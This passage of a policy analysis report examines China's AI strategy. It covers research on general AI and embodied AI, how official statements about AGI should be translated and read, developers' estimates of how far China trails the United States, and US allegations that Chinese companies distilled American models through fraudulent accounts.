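The study concluded that Chinese scientists were working on all of these subjects and that China's claim to be pursuing general AI was genuine. The papers it reviewed had more than 2,000 authors. Researchers with American affiliations contributed to 66 of the papers and those with British affiliations to 18, so the work was mainly Chinese.

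Beijing is clearly the main centre, but its share of the papers is probably smaller than the reported 70%. That figure is based on 587 papers, the sum of separate totals for five Beijing institutions, so a paper with authors from two of them counts twice. The totals for the twelve most productive institutions add up to 883, more than the number of papers in the whole corpus, so some papers must have been counted more than once.

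The study lists several limits. Countries seldom publish their strategic research. The team could not read Chinese theses, whose titles looked especially relevant. Although outsiders can inspect the 850 papers, they cannot reproduce the expert judgements used to select them. Modelling human thought also may not be the quickest way to general AI, and the study included large language models without focusing on them.

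The figure of 850 also doesn't measure the share of Chinese AI research aimed at general AI, because the team excluded thousands of papers on routine applications such as self-driving cars and face recognition. No one ran the same search on American papers. A similar search there might well have found as many.

### Wuhan's simulated society and the turn to robots

*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) covers a city its authors had previously missed. It relies mostly on Chinese news reports and the websites of institutes and local governments, with no fixed collection of papers. It describes two projects. In one, the Institute of Automation and Huawei were supplying AI to the city's factories, laboratories and businesses. In the other, an institute led by Peking University was building a "large-scale social simulator", a virtual society of millions of people that draws on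 data about real individuals, groups and public services. Its developers say it will help officials predict the effects of their decisions and manage the population.

Hannas and colleagues think the project is also meant to let an AI keep learning from the real world by managing a city, watching what happens and adjusting. The developers hope that this will lead to AGI. Hannas and colleagues expect Beijing to extend the project to other cities if it succeeds or seems to. The developers had announced version 1.0 by October 2024, but the report contains no test of whether the simulator predicts anything correctly or has made any AI more capable.

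The case for Wuhan depends on the method being much more efficient than training a large language model, because the city's computing power alone would not explain the interest. By September 2024 its AI Computing Center had a capacity of 400 petaflops, or 4 × 10^17 operations a second. At that rate, the center would need about 40 years to perform as many operations as xAI used to train Grok 4. With the 30 exaflops that officials projected for the whole city in 2025, the same work would take more than six months at full capacity.

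In December 2025 the team took up the same idea on a national scale in *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025). Embodied AI learns by acting through a body, such as a robot, a vehicle or a simulated figure, and observing the results. The team searched CSET's collection of scholarly databases and the Chinese database CNKI for papers from January 2022 to September 2025 with any of five phrases, two in Chinese and three in English, in their titles or abstracts. They kept papers with at least one author at a Chinese institution.

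The number of papers climbed from the second quarter of 2023 and jumped in the second quarter of 2025. Tsinghua University led with 43, followed by Peking University with 26. These numbers are small for almost four years' work, and the totals for the twelve leading institutions add up to only 199. The jump came just after the premier named embodied intelligence as a priority in March 2025. Some of the increase may be new research, and some may be roboticists adopting a phrase that had begun to attract money, but a search for the phrase can't distinguish between them.

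The authors concluded that China is on a path both to grow richer by using AI in its economy and to achieve AGI. They cautioned that it is hard to establish how well Chinese robots apply what they learn in simulation to the real world, and that giving an AI a body does not by itself produce AGI.

### Could another route to AGI surprise the United States?

Hannas and his co-authors argue that American companies and officials have committed almost entirely to large language models. They think these models invent facts and generalise poorly because they learn from descriptions of the world instead of contact with it. More data and chips might never fix this. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) collects similar doubts from Chinese scientists. China is funding several approaches to AI at once, so if language models stall and another approach works,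 the United States could be behind in a contest it had not been watching. Hannas wants the United States to diversify too. "Pouring billions more into data centers isn't enough," he told Newsweek, as quoted in CSET's *China's Next Level AI Could Overtake US*.

The argument for monitoring is persuasive. Benchmarks and chip counts track progress in language models, so they would give little warning of a breakthrough in, say, brain emulation. Monitoring Chinese work on such subjects also takes little effort compared with the harm a surprise could cause.

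Later results have weakened the claim that language models are near a dead end. The embodied AI report described them as having "limited reasoning ability", but within months several had completed the simulated network attack on which UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3. DeepSeek's R1, the biggest Chinese surprise of recent years, was also a language model. Hannas and colleagues fairly cite DeepSeek's rise as proof that the United States tracks Chinese AI poorly, but it came from the line of research that Americans were already watching most closely.

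Embodied AI and large models are less separate routes than the argument requires. Beijing's plan for embodied AI calls for a large model to act as the robot's "brain", and Mu-ming Poo, a leading Chinese neuroscientist whom Hannas and colleagues quote in support of embodiment, expects a language model to fill that role. If robots use large models this way, the American lead in models and compute will help American robotics too. A surprise Chinese advance would then have to come from something large models don't supply, such as better data from robots at work or cheaper machines.

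The usual Chinese term for general AI also has more than one reading. In 2022, Hannas and colleagues read it as Luong does, with no necessary link to human-level intelligence. A note in the 2025 report on embodied AI gives it the full meaning of the English "AGI". Many of the plans and papers they cite show a Chinese race for AGI only if the later reading is correct.

### From papers to working systems

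One objection to all these studies is that papers show interest and effort, while a surprise would require a working system. Some of the programmes, however, have produced working machines. By 2020, Zhejiang University and a neighbouring laboratory had built the "Darwin Mouse", a computer that emulates about 120 million neurons, roughly as many as a mouse has, on no more than 500 watts. Matching a mouse's neuron count is impressive engineering, but it is far from matching a mouse's abilities.

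Robots have made faster progress. In 2026 a humanoid robot won Beijing's second robot half-marathon with no human control in 50 minutes 26 seconds, faster than the human world record, according to Zhao (2026), in *Embodied AI*. The previous year's winner had relied on human control and taken more than two and a half hours. This progress took place outside the laboratory, and it partly answers the doubt about whether Chinese robots can cope with the physical world. But running is a single skill, and a robot that runs fast may still be unable to tidy an unfamiliar kitchen. To support the AGI claim, robots would have to learn many new tasks with little instruction, and do so better than robots that rely on ordinary large models.

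Other analysts put more weight on the industrial side. Chang, Arcesati and Junusova (2026), in *Embodied AI*, describe embodied AI as China's attempt to transform its robotics industry. Singer and Zvenyhorodskyi (2025), in *Embodied AI*, accept that leadership in the field could "in theory" put China ahead in the race for AGI, and give equal attention to China's sluggish economy and ageing population. CIW reports that China already accounted for 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. A country that automates its factories first could gain substantial economic and military strength without coming any closer to AGI, and American policymakers would need to respond to that differently than to an AGI programme.

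### What would be lost if China published less

Without published papers, analysts would lose their easiest way to find out who works where and on what, as well as a check on their own fears. In its 2023 study, CSET warned that hiding research leads to false assumptions and then to measures and countermeasures, and gave the Cold War "missile gap" as the textbook example. It added that a government that can no longer read its rival's journals will try to steal the information, which drives science further underground. American officials would also find it harder to identify Chinese scientists to discuss AI safety with.

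The figures so far show no general retreat from publishing. China's share of the 100 most-cited papers rose between 2021 and 2024, and its output on embodied AI was still growing in mid-2025. Companies in China and elsewhere are becoming more secretive about their models. According to Fudan University, the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades developers on how much they disclose, fell from 58 to 40. Stanford HAI names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as developers that no longer disclose basic facts about their largest models. By contrast, Moonshot AI published the size of Kimi K3, and DeepSeek issued a technical report with V4.

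These totals can't rule out selective secrecy, since a laboratory could publish many papers and withhold the most important one. Much commercial work also never appears in journals. Among the 25 institutions that published most on embodied AI, Hannas and colleagues found only one company, the state-owned telephone operator China Unicom, although one Beijing district has 297 companies in the field.

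## What Chinese leaders and people inside the labs say

Published papers cover little of what Chinese companies are building and don't show what the country's leaders hope to gain from AI, so analysts turn to what leaders and developers say. Leaders speak mainly through official plans and the summaries of closed meetings that the state news agency Xinhua publishes. Developers give interviews, talk to investors and describe their own models in technical reports. All of them want something from their audience, so a remark that goes against the speaker's interest deserves more weight than one that serves it.

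### The 2017 plan

Chinese officials still work towards the goals in the State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017). The State Council, China's cabinet, aimed for China to keep pace with the most advanced AI in the world by 2020, make major breakthroughs in theory by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also set targets for the size of the core AI industry of 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030.

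The State Council gave several reasons for the effort. It called AI "a new focus of international competition" and urged China to "firmly seize the strategic initiative", but it also called AI "a new engine of economic development". Its other reasons included an ageing population, better public services and "social stability", which AI would help to maintain by detecting changes in the public's mood. The State Council also admitted that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. Readers can accurately quote the plan as evidence of either a race or an industrial policy.

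China may have reached the industrial target about four years early. In a July 2026 speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China's leader, Xi Jinping, valued the country's "core smart economy industries" at 1 trillion yuan or more, the amount planned for 2030 (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). However, the two figures may not cover the same industries.

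### Xi's study sessions of 2018 and 2025

Roughly every six weeks the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, holds a study session at which an outside expert lectures and Xi gives a speech. Two sessions have dealt specifically with AI, in October 2018 and April 2025. Outsiders see only Xinhua's summaries, and the English ones can be less detailed than the Chinese. DigiChina, a Stanford project that translates Chinese technology policy, noted in *Xi Jinping Calls for 'Healthy Development' of AI* (2018) that official media had given considerably less detail in English.

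In 2018 Xi urged scientists to explore uncharted parts of AI and seek "disruptive" breakthroughs in theory, methods and tools. By April 2025, DeepSeek had released R1 and US chip controls had been in force for two and a half years. That month, Xi told the Politburo to "face disparities head-on", master high-end chips and basic software, and speed up new laws and systems for monitoring risk, according to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), translated by CSET.

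Helen Toner of CSET, writing in DigiChina's *Xi’s Message to the Politburo on AI*, pointed out that Xinhua's summary did not mention large language models, AGI or superintelligence. The lecturer, Zheng Nanning, was an established researcher in computer vision and pattern recognition, which are not the areas behind the current boom. Toner cautioned that this was only a brief glimpse of the party's thinking. The leadership would also be unlikely to announce a secret programme in a published summary, so the summary shows what it chose to stress but is weak evidence about what it may have left out.

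### How one passage changes in translation

The sentence from April 2025 that Americans quote most as evidence of a race contains the phrase 占领先机、赢得优势. CSET translates it as "seize this critical moment and win superiority". In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (2025), Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, translates it first as "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" and later as "gaining the upper hand and securing an advantage".

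The adjective "decisive" suggests a single moment that settles the contest for good, which is what many Americans expect of AGI. The Chinese noun *xianji* means something closer to an early opening, the benefit of moving first. It implies that there are rivals, but not that the first to move keeps the advantage.

The rest of the sentence and the text around it also narrow the meaning. Xi says China needs breakthroughs in theory, methods and tools to win the advantage, then turns to chips, software, industry and data. Xinhua emphasized self-reliance and practical applications in its headline and in its English report, *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025), which opens with Xi's call to "prioritize practical application".

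"Initiative", the other word that suggests a race, has a longer history. In 2018 Xi called AI what Johnson translates as "a key strategic lever for us to seize the initiative" in global technological competition. CCAS, an Indian research centre, translates the phrase as "an important strategic starting point for our winning the initiative" in *POLITBURO MEETING ON AI*. The two wordings differ little, but Johnson's English omits the economic half of the sentence. It ends with AI as a resource for "leapfrog development", while the Chinese text he prints beside it continues with industrial upgrading and an overall jump in productivity.

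In 2025 the phrase was "firmly grasp the initiative in AI development and governance". Nobody can win a race in governance, so "initiative" here more plausibly means freedom to act without waiting on others. That fits Xi's demand for an AI system that is *zizhu kekong*, which CSET translates as "autonomously controllable". DigiChina's editor explains that the term clearly means independence from troublesome foreign suppliers or interference, though an English reader might picture machines acting by themselves.

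Taken as a whole, the passage describes a country that sees itself as in competition, fears being cut off from American technology and wants AI to raise output. AGI would be compatible with all of this, but the passage contains no call for it.

### AI Plus and the statements of 2026

The AI Plus initiative turned these aims into instructions for ministries and local governments. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) calls for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) and a new generation of smart devices to exceed 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Smart devices include AI phones and internet-connected cars, so China could get a long way towards these targets without frontier models. The State Council also supports more ambitious work, including new model designs and very large computing clusters, but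 sets no date for reaching any level of machine intelligence.

China's 15th Five-Year Plan of March 2026, which guides policy until 2030, gives AI far more prominence than the previous plan did. In DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counts 52 mentions of AI, compared with six in the 2021 plan. The new plan also includes a clause that the consultancy Trivium China translates as "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Trivium's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document.

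It may not have been the first, because the six characters for general AI, 通用人工智能, already appear in a phrase that Johnson quotes from the 2017 plan, about "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory". Chinese has no spaces between words, so the phrase could refer to models of general AI or to general models for AI. Even where the grouping is clear, the term has the double meaning that Luong and Hannas describe. GovAI's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* lists three translations: artificial general intelligence, general artificial intelligence and general-purpose artificial intelligence. Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology policy, chose "general-purpose AI" for the clause in the Five-Year Plan.

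People can therefore read the same clause very differently. A post on the forum LessWrong is titled *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, although its author complains that AGI gets less than half a sentence in 140 pages. Analysts at Trivium China think the verb "explore" suggests that Beijing isn't convinced that scaling up current models is the only route to AGI, or that it doesn't want to tie national strategy to a contested idea. Costigan adds that the government's work report for 2026, which sets priorities for one year, left out AGI. She takes this to mean that Beijing regards it as a longer-term goal.

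Competitive language is easier to find in the plan. It calls for China to win "the strategic initiative" amid "fierce international competition", which Chorzempa compares with the American AI Action Plan's aim of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan also calls for China to become a "superpower" in manufacturing, product quality, aerospace, transport and cyberspace. Such language is normal in a document of this kind, so its use about AI has no special significance.

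On 20 January 2026, Xi told ministers that AI was an "epoch-making technological transformation" and compared it to the industrial revolution, but named it alongside quantum computing and biotechnology, according to OODA Loop's *Xi Jinping calls AI ‘epoch-making’ as China’s focus tightens on domestic tech* (2026). Ten days later he led a Politburo session on future industries. Its message was to use China's comparative advantages and "pursue steady progress", according to the translation in CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026). In February the premier, Li Qiang, called for a push in innovation, industrial growth and application, according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for comprehensive push in AI innovation, application* (2026).

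Xi's speech in Shanghai that July is the fullest public statement of his views on AI. He asked how people should "get along with thinking machines", praised open-source models and insisted that AI stay "always under human control". He also called for measures to "forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that this was his first known reference to loss of control over AI in particular. She doubts that he meant the phrase as Western safety researchers do, since Chinese officials also use "control" to mean political control and independence from foreign technology.

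He never mentioned AGI in the speech, but that is weak evidence about his intentions because he was trying to win over foreign governments. He offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses, celebrated a new international AI organisation based in Shanghai and objected to "overstretching the national security concept", an apparent reference to American export controls. He had good reason to talk about sharing rather than a race, whatever he had ordered at home.

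### Does the leadership want AGI?

Johnson thinks China's leaders have aimed for AGI for years. In his view, "frontier" AI in party language has always included general intelligence, so Xi's 2018 call for disruptive breakthroughs presupposed an AGI ambition "even if the term itself was not used". Local governments then made the ambition explicit. Beijing's city government helped found an institute for general AI in 2020 and published measures in 2023 for "exploring new paths toward AGI". Anhui province adopted a three-year plan for general AI, and in April 2025 Shanghai listed five branches of it, from embodied to brain-inspired intelligence. Johnson also thinks China can pursue both AGI and everyday applications. He argues that wide use brings in money and political support for frontier research, which in turn gives China systems that no foreign government can switch off.

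That last point is his best. American companies are putting AI into factories and also want AGI, which weakens the argument that a country cannot do both. His reading of the documents is less convincing. If silence about AGI in 2018 and mentions of it in 2023 are both evidence that China wants AGI, it is hard to see what a Chinese official could have written that would be evidence against it. He also links the AI Plus targets to AGI, although those targets are for how many people use agents and smart devices.

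The local policies have the same vocabulary problem. Kyle Chan observes in his newsletter, High Capacity, that Beijing's 2023 measures use the terms for AI and AGI almost interchangeably. They promise the usual support for computing, data and models, without suggesting that society will change radically. The sceptic in *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate published by ChinaTalk, says much the same of the early policies on general-purpose AI, whose details are about health care, government services, city management and self-driving cars.

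Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI, the opposite of Johnson's view. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026) describes their priorities as efficient models, wide adoption, AI in physical products and a domestic supply of chips. The way the state distributes its help supports his view. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, notes in DigiChina's forum on the 2025 session that after ChatGPT appeared, the government worked on making computing power and data available across the country instead of concentrating resources on a few chosen AGI developers. A government in a hurry to build AGI with scarce chips would more likely have concentrated its resources.

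Chan attributes China's direction partly to policy and partly to constraints, above all a shortage of advanced chips and capital, but he leaves open how much of it is a choice. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026. "If everything boiled down to compute and the race to AGI," Chan told Congress, the United States would have the decisive advantage. Beijing therefore has a motive to define the contest as one of adoption, where it expects to do well. If better Chinese chips or looser export controls eased the chip shortage, Beijing's stated priorities might change.

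Costigan takes a middle position. She thinks officials tacitly support AGI as long as it proves economically useful and comes with basic safety mechanisms, and that they have signalled to companies that it mustn't become China's only approach. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the journalist Derek Thompson that Americans fit each new result into a story that ends in AGI, whereas China's leaders judge new evidence "without the conclusion in mind" (Thompson 2026, *How China Thinks About AI*). If Sheehan is right, the Chinese leaders' position could shift quickly once the evidence persuades them.

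CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026) is the most careful recent assessment of whether, and how far, China is pursuing AGI. CNAS considered four interpretations of what is happening in the country and concluded that China's approach is probably a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four. AGI is moving up Beijing's list of AI priorities but is "not the North Star" that it is in Silicon Valley, and it might never become one.

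This fits the documents better than either Johnson's or Chan's position alone. Johnson wrote in October 2025 that AGI was becoming an explicit policy goal, and five months later the Five-Year Plan named general AI, so he was right about the direction. But the plan calls only for exploring it, while the targets with dates and numbers concern adoption. Chan's statement that AGI is not the goal holds for those targets but is too strong for a government that now plans to explore general AI. There is still no convincing evidence that the Chinese state is racing for AGI, such as an order to pool the country's best chips in one or two laboratories.

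### What the developers say they are building

China's AI companies talk about AGI much more openly than its government does. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, named it as his company's goal in 2024, when DeepSeek was little known abroad. He repeated the commitment privately to investors in May 2026, according to a leaked transcript that Thompson cites. The transcript alone would prove little, because founders have reason to sound ambitious to investors, but it is more credible that he means it because he stated the same goal before DeepSeek became famous.

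Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, went further in September 2025, calling AGI "a certainty" and artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal. Johnson quotes this as a sign that the party-state now sees general intelligence as attainable and necessary. It is better evidence about Alibaba than about the party-state, because the company rents out computing power and had an expensive building programme to justify to shareholders. Moonshot AI also says its goal is AGI. Chorzempa, who calls himself an outlier, told Thompson that Chinese firms take AGI more seriously than most people believe, and that some talk on their earnings calls about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

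Chinese researchers and executives have given few public timelines for AGI, and those few are vague. Liang said in a 2024 interview with the business site 36Kr that AGI might take two, five or ten years and would come within our lifetimes. Robin Li, who runs the search company Baidu, said the same year that it was more than ten years away. Baidu was then urging the industry to build applications instead of more models, and a distant AGI suited that argument. By comparison, OpenAI's Sam Altman described AGI in February 2026 as "a near-term thing", and in January Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted an equivalent within 12 to 24 months. The Chinese remarks are older, and the technology has improved a great deal since, which explains some of the difference.

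Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab finds that some Chinese scientists expect human-level intelligence to emerge gradually, through robots and contact with the physical world, while Americans more often imagine a sudden explosion driven by software. Qian suspects that these expectations reflect what each country already has, factories in China and chips in the United States. Thompson reports, however, that Chinese researchers are writing more papers on what they call "L5" AI, which could govern its own improvement without human help, an idea much closer to the American one.

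Chorzempa says Chinese labs see themselves as fast followers that can leave the hard work on alignment and security to the Americans and build on it afterwards. This helps explain how the companies can be ambitious while trailing the leaders.

### Estimates of the gap, and how they turned out

People inside the companies have also estimated the gap between the two countries. They know their own unreleased work and shortages better than any outside tester, but they too have to guess at their rivals' unreleased work.

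| Speaker | Estimate | Reason to shade it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, on the time before DeepSeek R1 | It led by four to six months | A lead attracts investors, and a narrow one attracts help from Washington |
| Lin Junyang of Alibaba, January 2026 | At most a 20% chance that a Chinese company overtakes the leading US firms in three to five years | Modesty strengthens a plea for more computing power and draws less attention from US regulators |
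| Tang Jie of Z.ai, January 2026 | The gap may be widening | The same plea, though his company had just sold shares and stood to gain from optimism |
| DeepSeek, spring 2026 | V4 trails the frontier by roughly three to six months | It wanted users, and it chose the tests |
| Anthropic, mid-2026 | Six to nine months | It sells the models that are supposed to be ahead |

The lower end of OpenAI's figure was about right. OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. But DeepSeek had released its own preview in November 2024, only ten weeks after OpenAI's, so the lead was shorter than OpenAI claimed if measured from preview to preview.

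Lin and Tang spoke at the same conference in Beijing. Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said he was pessimistic because American laboratories could devote a great deal of computing power to research on the next generation of models, while his own team used most of its computing power to serve existing customers. This explanation is more persuasive than the 20% figure attached to it, because he dealt with the bottleneck every day and his account agrees with outside evidence on chips and spending.

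Lin's forecast covers several more years, and no Chinese company has yet taken the overall lead. Even if one did, that wouldn't prove him wrong, because events with a 20% chance happen one time in five.

Tang founded Z.ai, which had listed in Hong Kong only days before. He warned that the success of Chinese open-weight releases might make people think China had overtaken the United States when the gap might be growing. His warning is worth taking seriously because a founder with new shareholders has little to gain from making it. But the gap has not grown when measured in months, as UK AISI's and CAISI's estimates of the lag have fallen.

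Tang could still be right about the difference in ability, which can grow even if the lag in months stays the same. The published tests don't measure that difference on a single unchanged scale through 2026, so they can't show whether it grew.

If CAISI's estimate of eight months is correct, DeepSeek understated how far behind V4 was. Still, the company voluntarily acknowledged that it was behind, as Moonshot later did with K3. Chinese developers seem fairly reliable about whether they are behind, but less so about how far.

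Anthropic's estimate of six to nine months agreed well with CAISI's tests of V4 and GLM-5.2. It fits Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro less well, because on some measures they trailed American models by only three or four months. Anthropic may have counted from models it had finished but not released, which would lengthen its lead by an amount outsiders cannot check.

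## Distillation and theft: what US agencies allege

Developers in both countries agree that Chinese models trail American ones by some months. US agencies think the gap is not longer because Chinese companies have been training their models on the outputs of American ones.

### How one model learns from another

In distillation, a strong "teacher" model answers questions and a weaker "student" model learns to answer in the same way. Google researchers developed the method in 2015 for recognising images and speech, according to Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. Given a photograph of a husky, a teacher might assign a probability of 90% to "dog", 9% to "wolf" and 1% to "car". Those three numbers contain more information than the label "dog", because they also show that huskies resemble wolves more than cars. Training adjusts the student to make this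 quantity as small as possible:

L = −Σ p_T(y) log p_S(y)

Here p_T(y) and p_S(y) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to the answer y, and the sum runs over all possible answers. L is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

Customers of a commercial chatbot usually get only its written answers, so a developer who distils one uses those answers as examples to train another model, called the student. Training makes the student more likely to produce the same text, token by token. With enough examples, the student learns how the original model, called the teacher, breaks a problem into steps or when it uses a tool. The teacher can also grade the student's attempts or write new problems to train it on.

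Distillation is cheap because the teacher model's developer has already paid for the failed experiments, expert-written examples and huge training runs. At an illustrative price of $15 per million tokens, a billion tokens of answers would cost $15,000. A team can also reuse each answer. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described turning about 5,000 selected answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to improve Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, according to a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

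That student was already a capable model that Alibaba had trained at its own expense. Distillation can shorten or replace some stages of development, but as Toner told the senators, it cannot "steal" a whole model. A thief would need the model's weights, which probably take up several terabytes for a leading model.

Much distillation is also routine. Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling its larger ones, and academics often distil commercial models for research. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who has led the administration's complaints, as writing that legitimate distillation plays "a vital role" in open AI development.

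OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' outputs to build competing models, so a rival that does this without permission breaks a contract. It is unsettled whether the rival also commits a crime. Courts have not yet decided whether a model's outputs can count as trade secrets. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) suggests that charges of unauthorised computer access might fit better where a company used false credentials.

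### The companies' disclosures of February 2026

Soon after R1's release in January 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft claimed that DeepSeek had trained the model partly on ChatGPT, according to FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026). On 12 February 2026, OpenAI took the complaint to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party in a letter. It accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American work and said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs of US models automatically, Seetharaman and Arámburo reported in *OpenAI says China's DeepSeek trained its AI by distilling US models* (2026). Elsewhere in the letter, OpenAI more cautiously described its evidence as "indicative of ongoing attempts", according to Defense One (2026).

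Eleven days later, Anthropic reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models had come through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, and over 150,000, or about 1% of the total, to DeepSeek, the company that most worried Washington.

Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in these attributions, which it based on network addresses, account data and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers. Outsiders can't check these claims because Anthropic published only one approximate example of the prompts and no account records.

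Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, it observed MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This strongly suggests that MiniMax valued the newest American model's answers, but Anthropic did not report how much they improved MiniMax's own model.

Anthropic also argued that people wrongly treat rapid Chinese progress as proof that export controls have failed, when much of that progress depends on American models. This may be true, but the argument suits Anthropic's interests, since the company supports the controls and competes with the firms it accuses.

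### From the White House memo to the September advisory

On 23 April 2026, Kratsios sent a memorandum to the heads of federal agencies alleging "industrial-scale" campaigns by foreign actors based mainly in China. It was the government's first formal accusation of this kind, but it relied on unpublished information and named no company. Kratsios conceded that the models produced by these campaigns do not match the full abilities of the American originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Axios reported that he also predicted trouble for anyone building on "such fragile foundations". In July, after Kimi K3 came out, the administration accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable.

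The longest list of accusations is in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), published on 8 September. The agencies wrote that six companies had extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" since at least late 2024, and that distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy. The table summarises their allegations.

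| Company | Period | American models it allegedly distilled |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Since late 2024 | Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok |
| Moonshot AI | Since mid-2025 | Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude and GPT-5 |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude and Gemini |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude and GPT |
| Z.ai | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus |

The agencies also called DeepSeek's training cost of $5.6 million "misleading" because it left out the true cost of the distilled data. DeepSeek had said in its technical report on V3 that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments, though headlines suggested it covered more.

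The agencies list twelve American models that they say DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Most of the twelve came out after R1's release in January 2025, and one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did not come out until late September 2025. DeepSeek could have used these later models to train updated versions of R1 and V3, but not the original R1 that surprised Washington. The discrepancy may just be careless drafting. Still, R1 persuaded many people that China could build frontier models cheaply, and the published list does little to show how much of R1 was copied.

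The timeline for Kimi K3 is tighter but possible. The agencies say that Moonshot took "significant" data from Fable 5. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and K3 came out on 16 July, which left Moonshot about six weeks at most to use the data. Moonshot must have done most of the training for so large a model before Fable 5's release, so Fable's answers could have shaped only the final stages, when developers teach a model to carry out tasks.

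### What outsiders can check

The agencies said the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes that the agencies hedged this claim of awareness and did not say that Beijing directed the campaigns. The evidence behind the claim is not public. In April, Toner had urged the FBI and the intelligence agencies to find out whether Chinese companies coordinate their distillation and whether the government helps them, which suggests that neither question could be answered from the public record.

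The best public evidence comes from China. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and official documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for smaller Qwen models. Beijing encourages distillation generally to put cheap AI into factories, but the official documents contain no instructions for companies to distil American models.

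An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found that Chinese military researchers had used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train defence systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). This matters for security even if it does little to narrow the overall gap between US and Chinese AI, because a military laboratory may need only a small model that does one job well.

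These documents leave little doubt that Chinese organisations distil American models, but they give much less evidence on whether distillation is the "core" of anyone's strategy. The published projects are small, and the large campaigns are visible only in the American companies' records. The agencies inferred the importance of distillation from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but scale is a poor measure of importance. If each of Anthropic's 16 million exchanges ran to 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion tokens, about 1% of a training set of three trillion. That doesn't show that distillation is unimportant, because a small amount of well-chosen data late in training can matter far more than its share suggests.

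### How Beijing and the companies have replied

The Chinese embassy in Washington called the April allegations "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. In September its spokesman, Liu Chang, dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's progress in AI. None of the six companies answered requests for comment on the advisory. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had also not commented when Anthropic accused them in February.

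Chinese officials were less dismissive in private. At talks in Chengdu in July 2026, US Commerce Department officials warned Chinese regulators that some of this activity could amount to intellectual property theft. According to a US official who spoke to Reuters, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique, said it was open to acting against actual theft, and made no concrete commitment.

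Critics also call the American position hypocritical. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that the US developers face lawsuits from artists, authors and media organisations who say the companies trained on their work illegally. The comparison weakens the developers' moral case, but it does not affect whether the Chinese companies did what the agencies allege.

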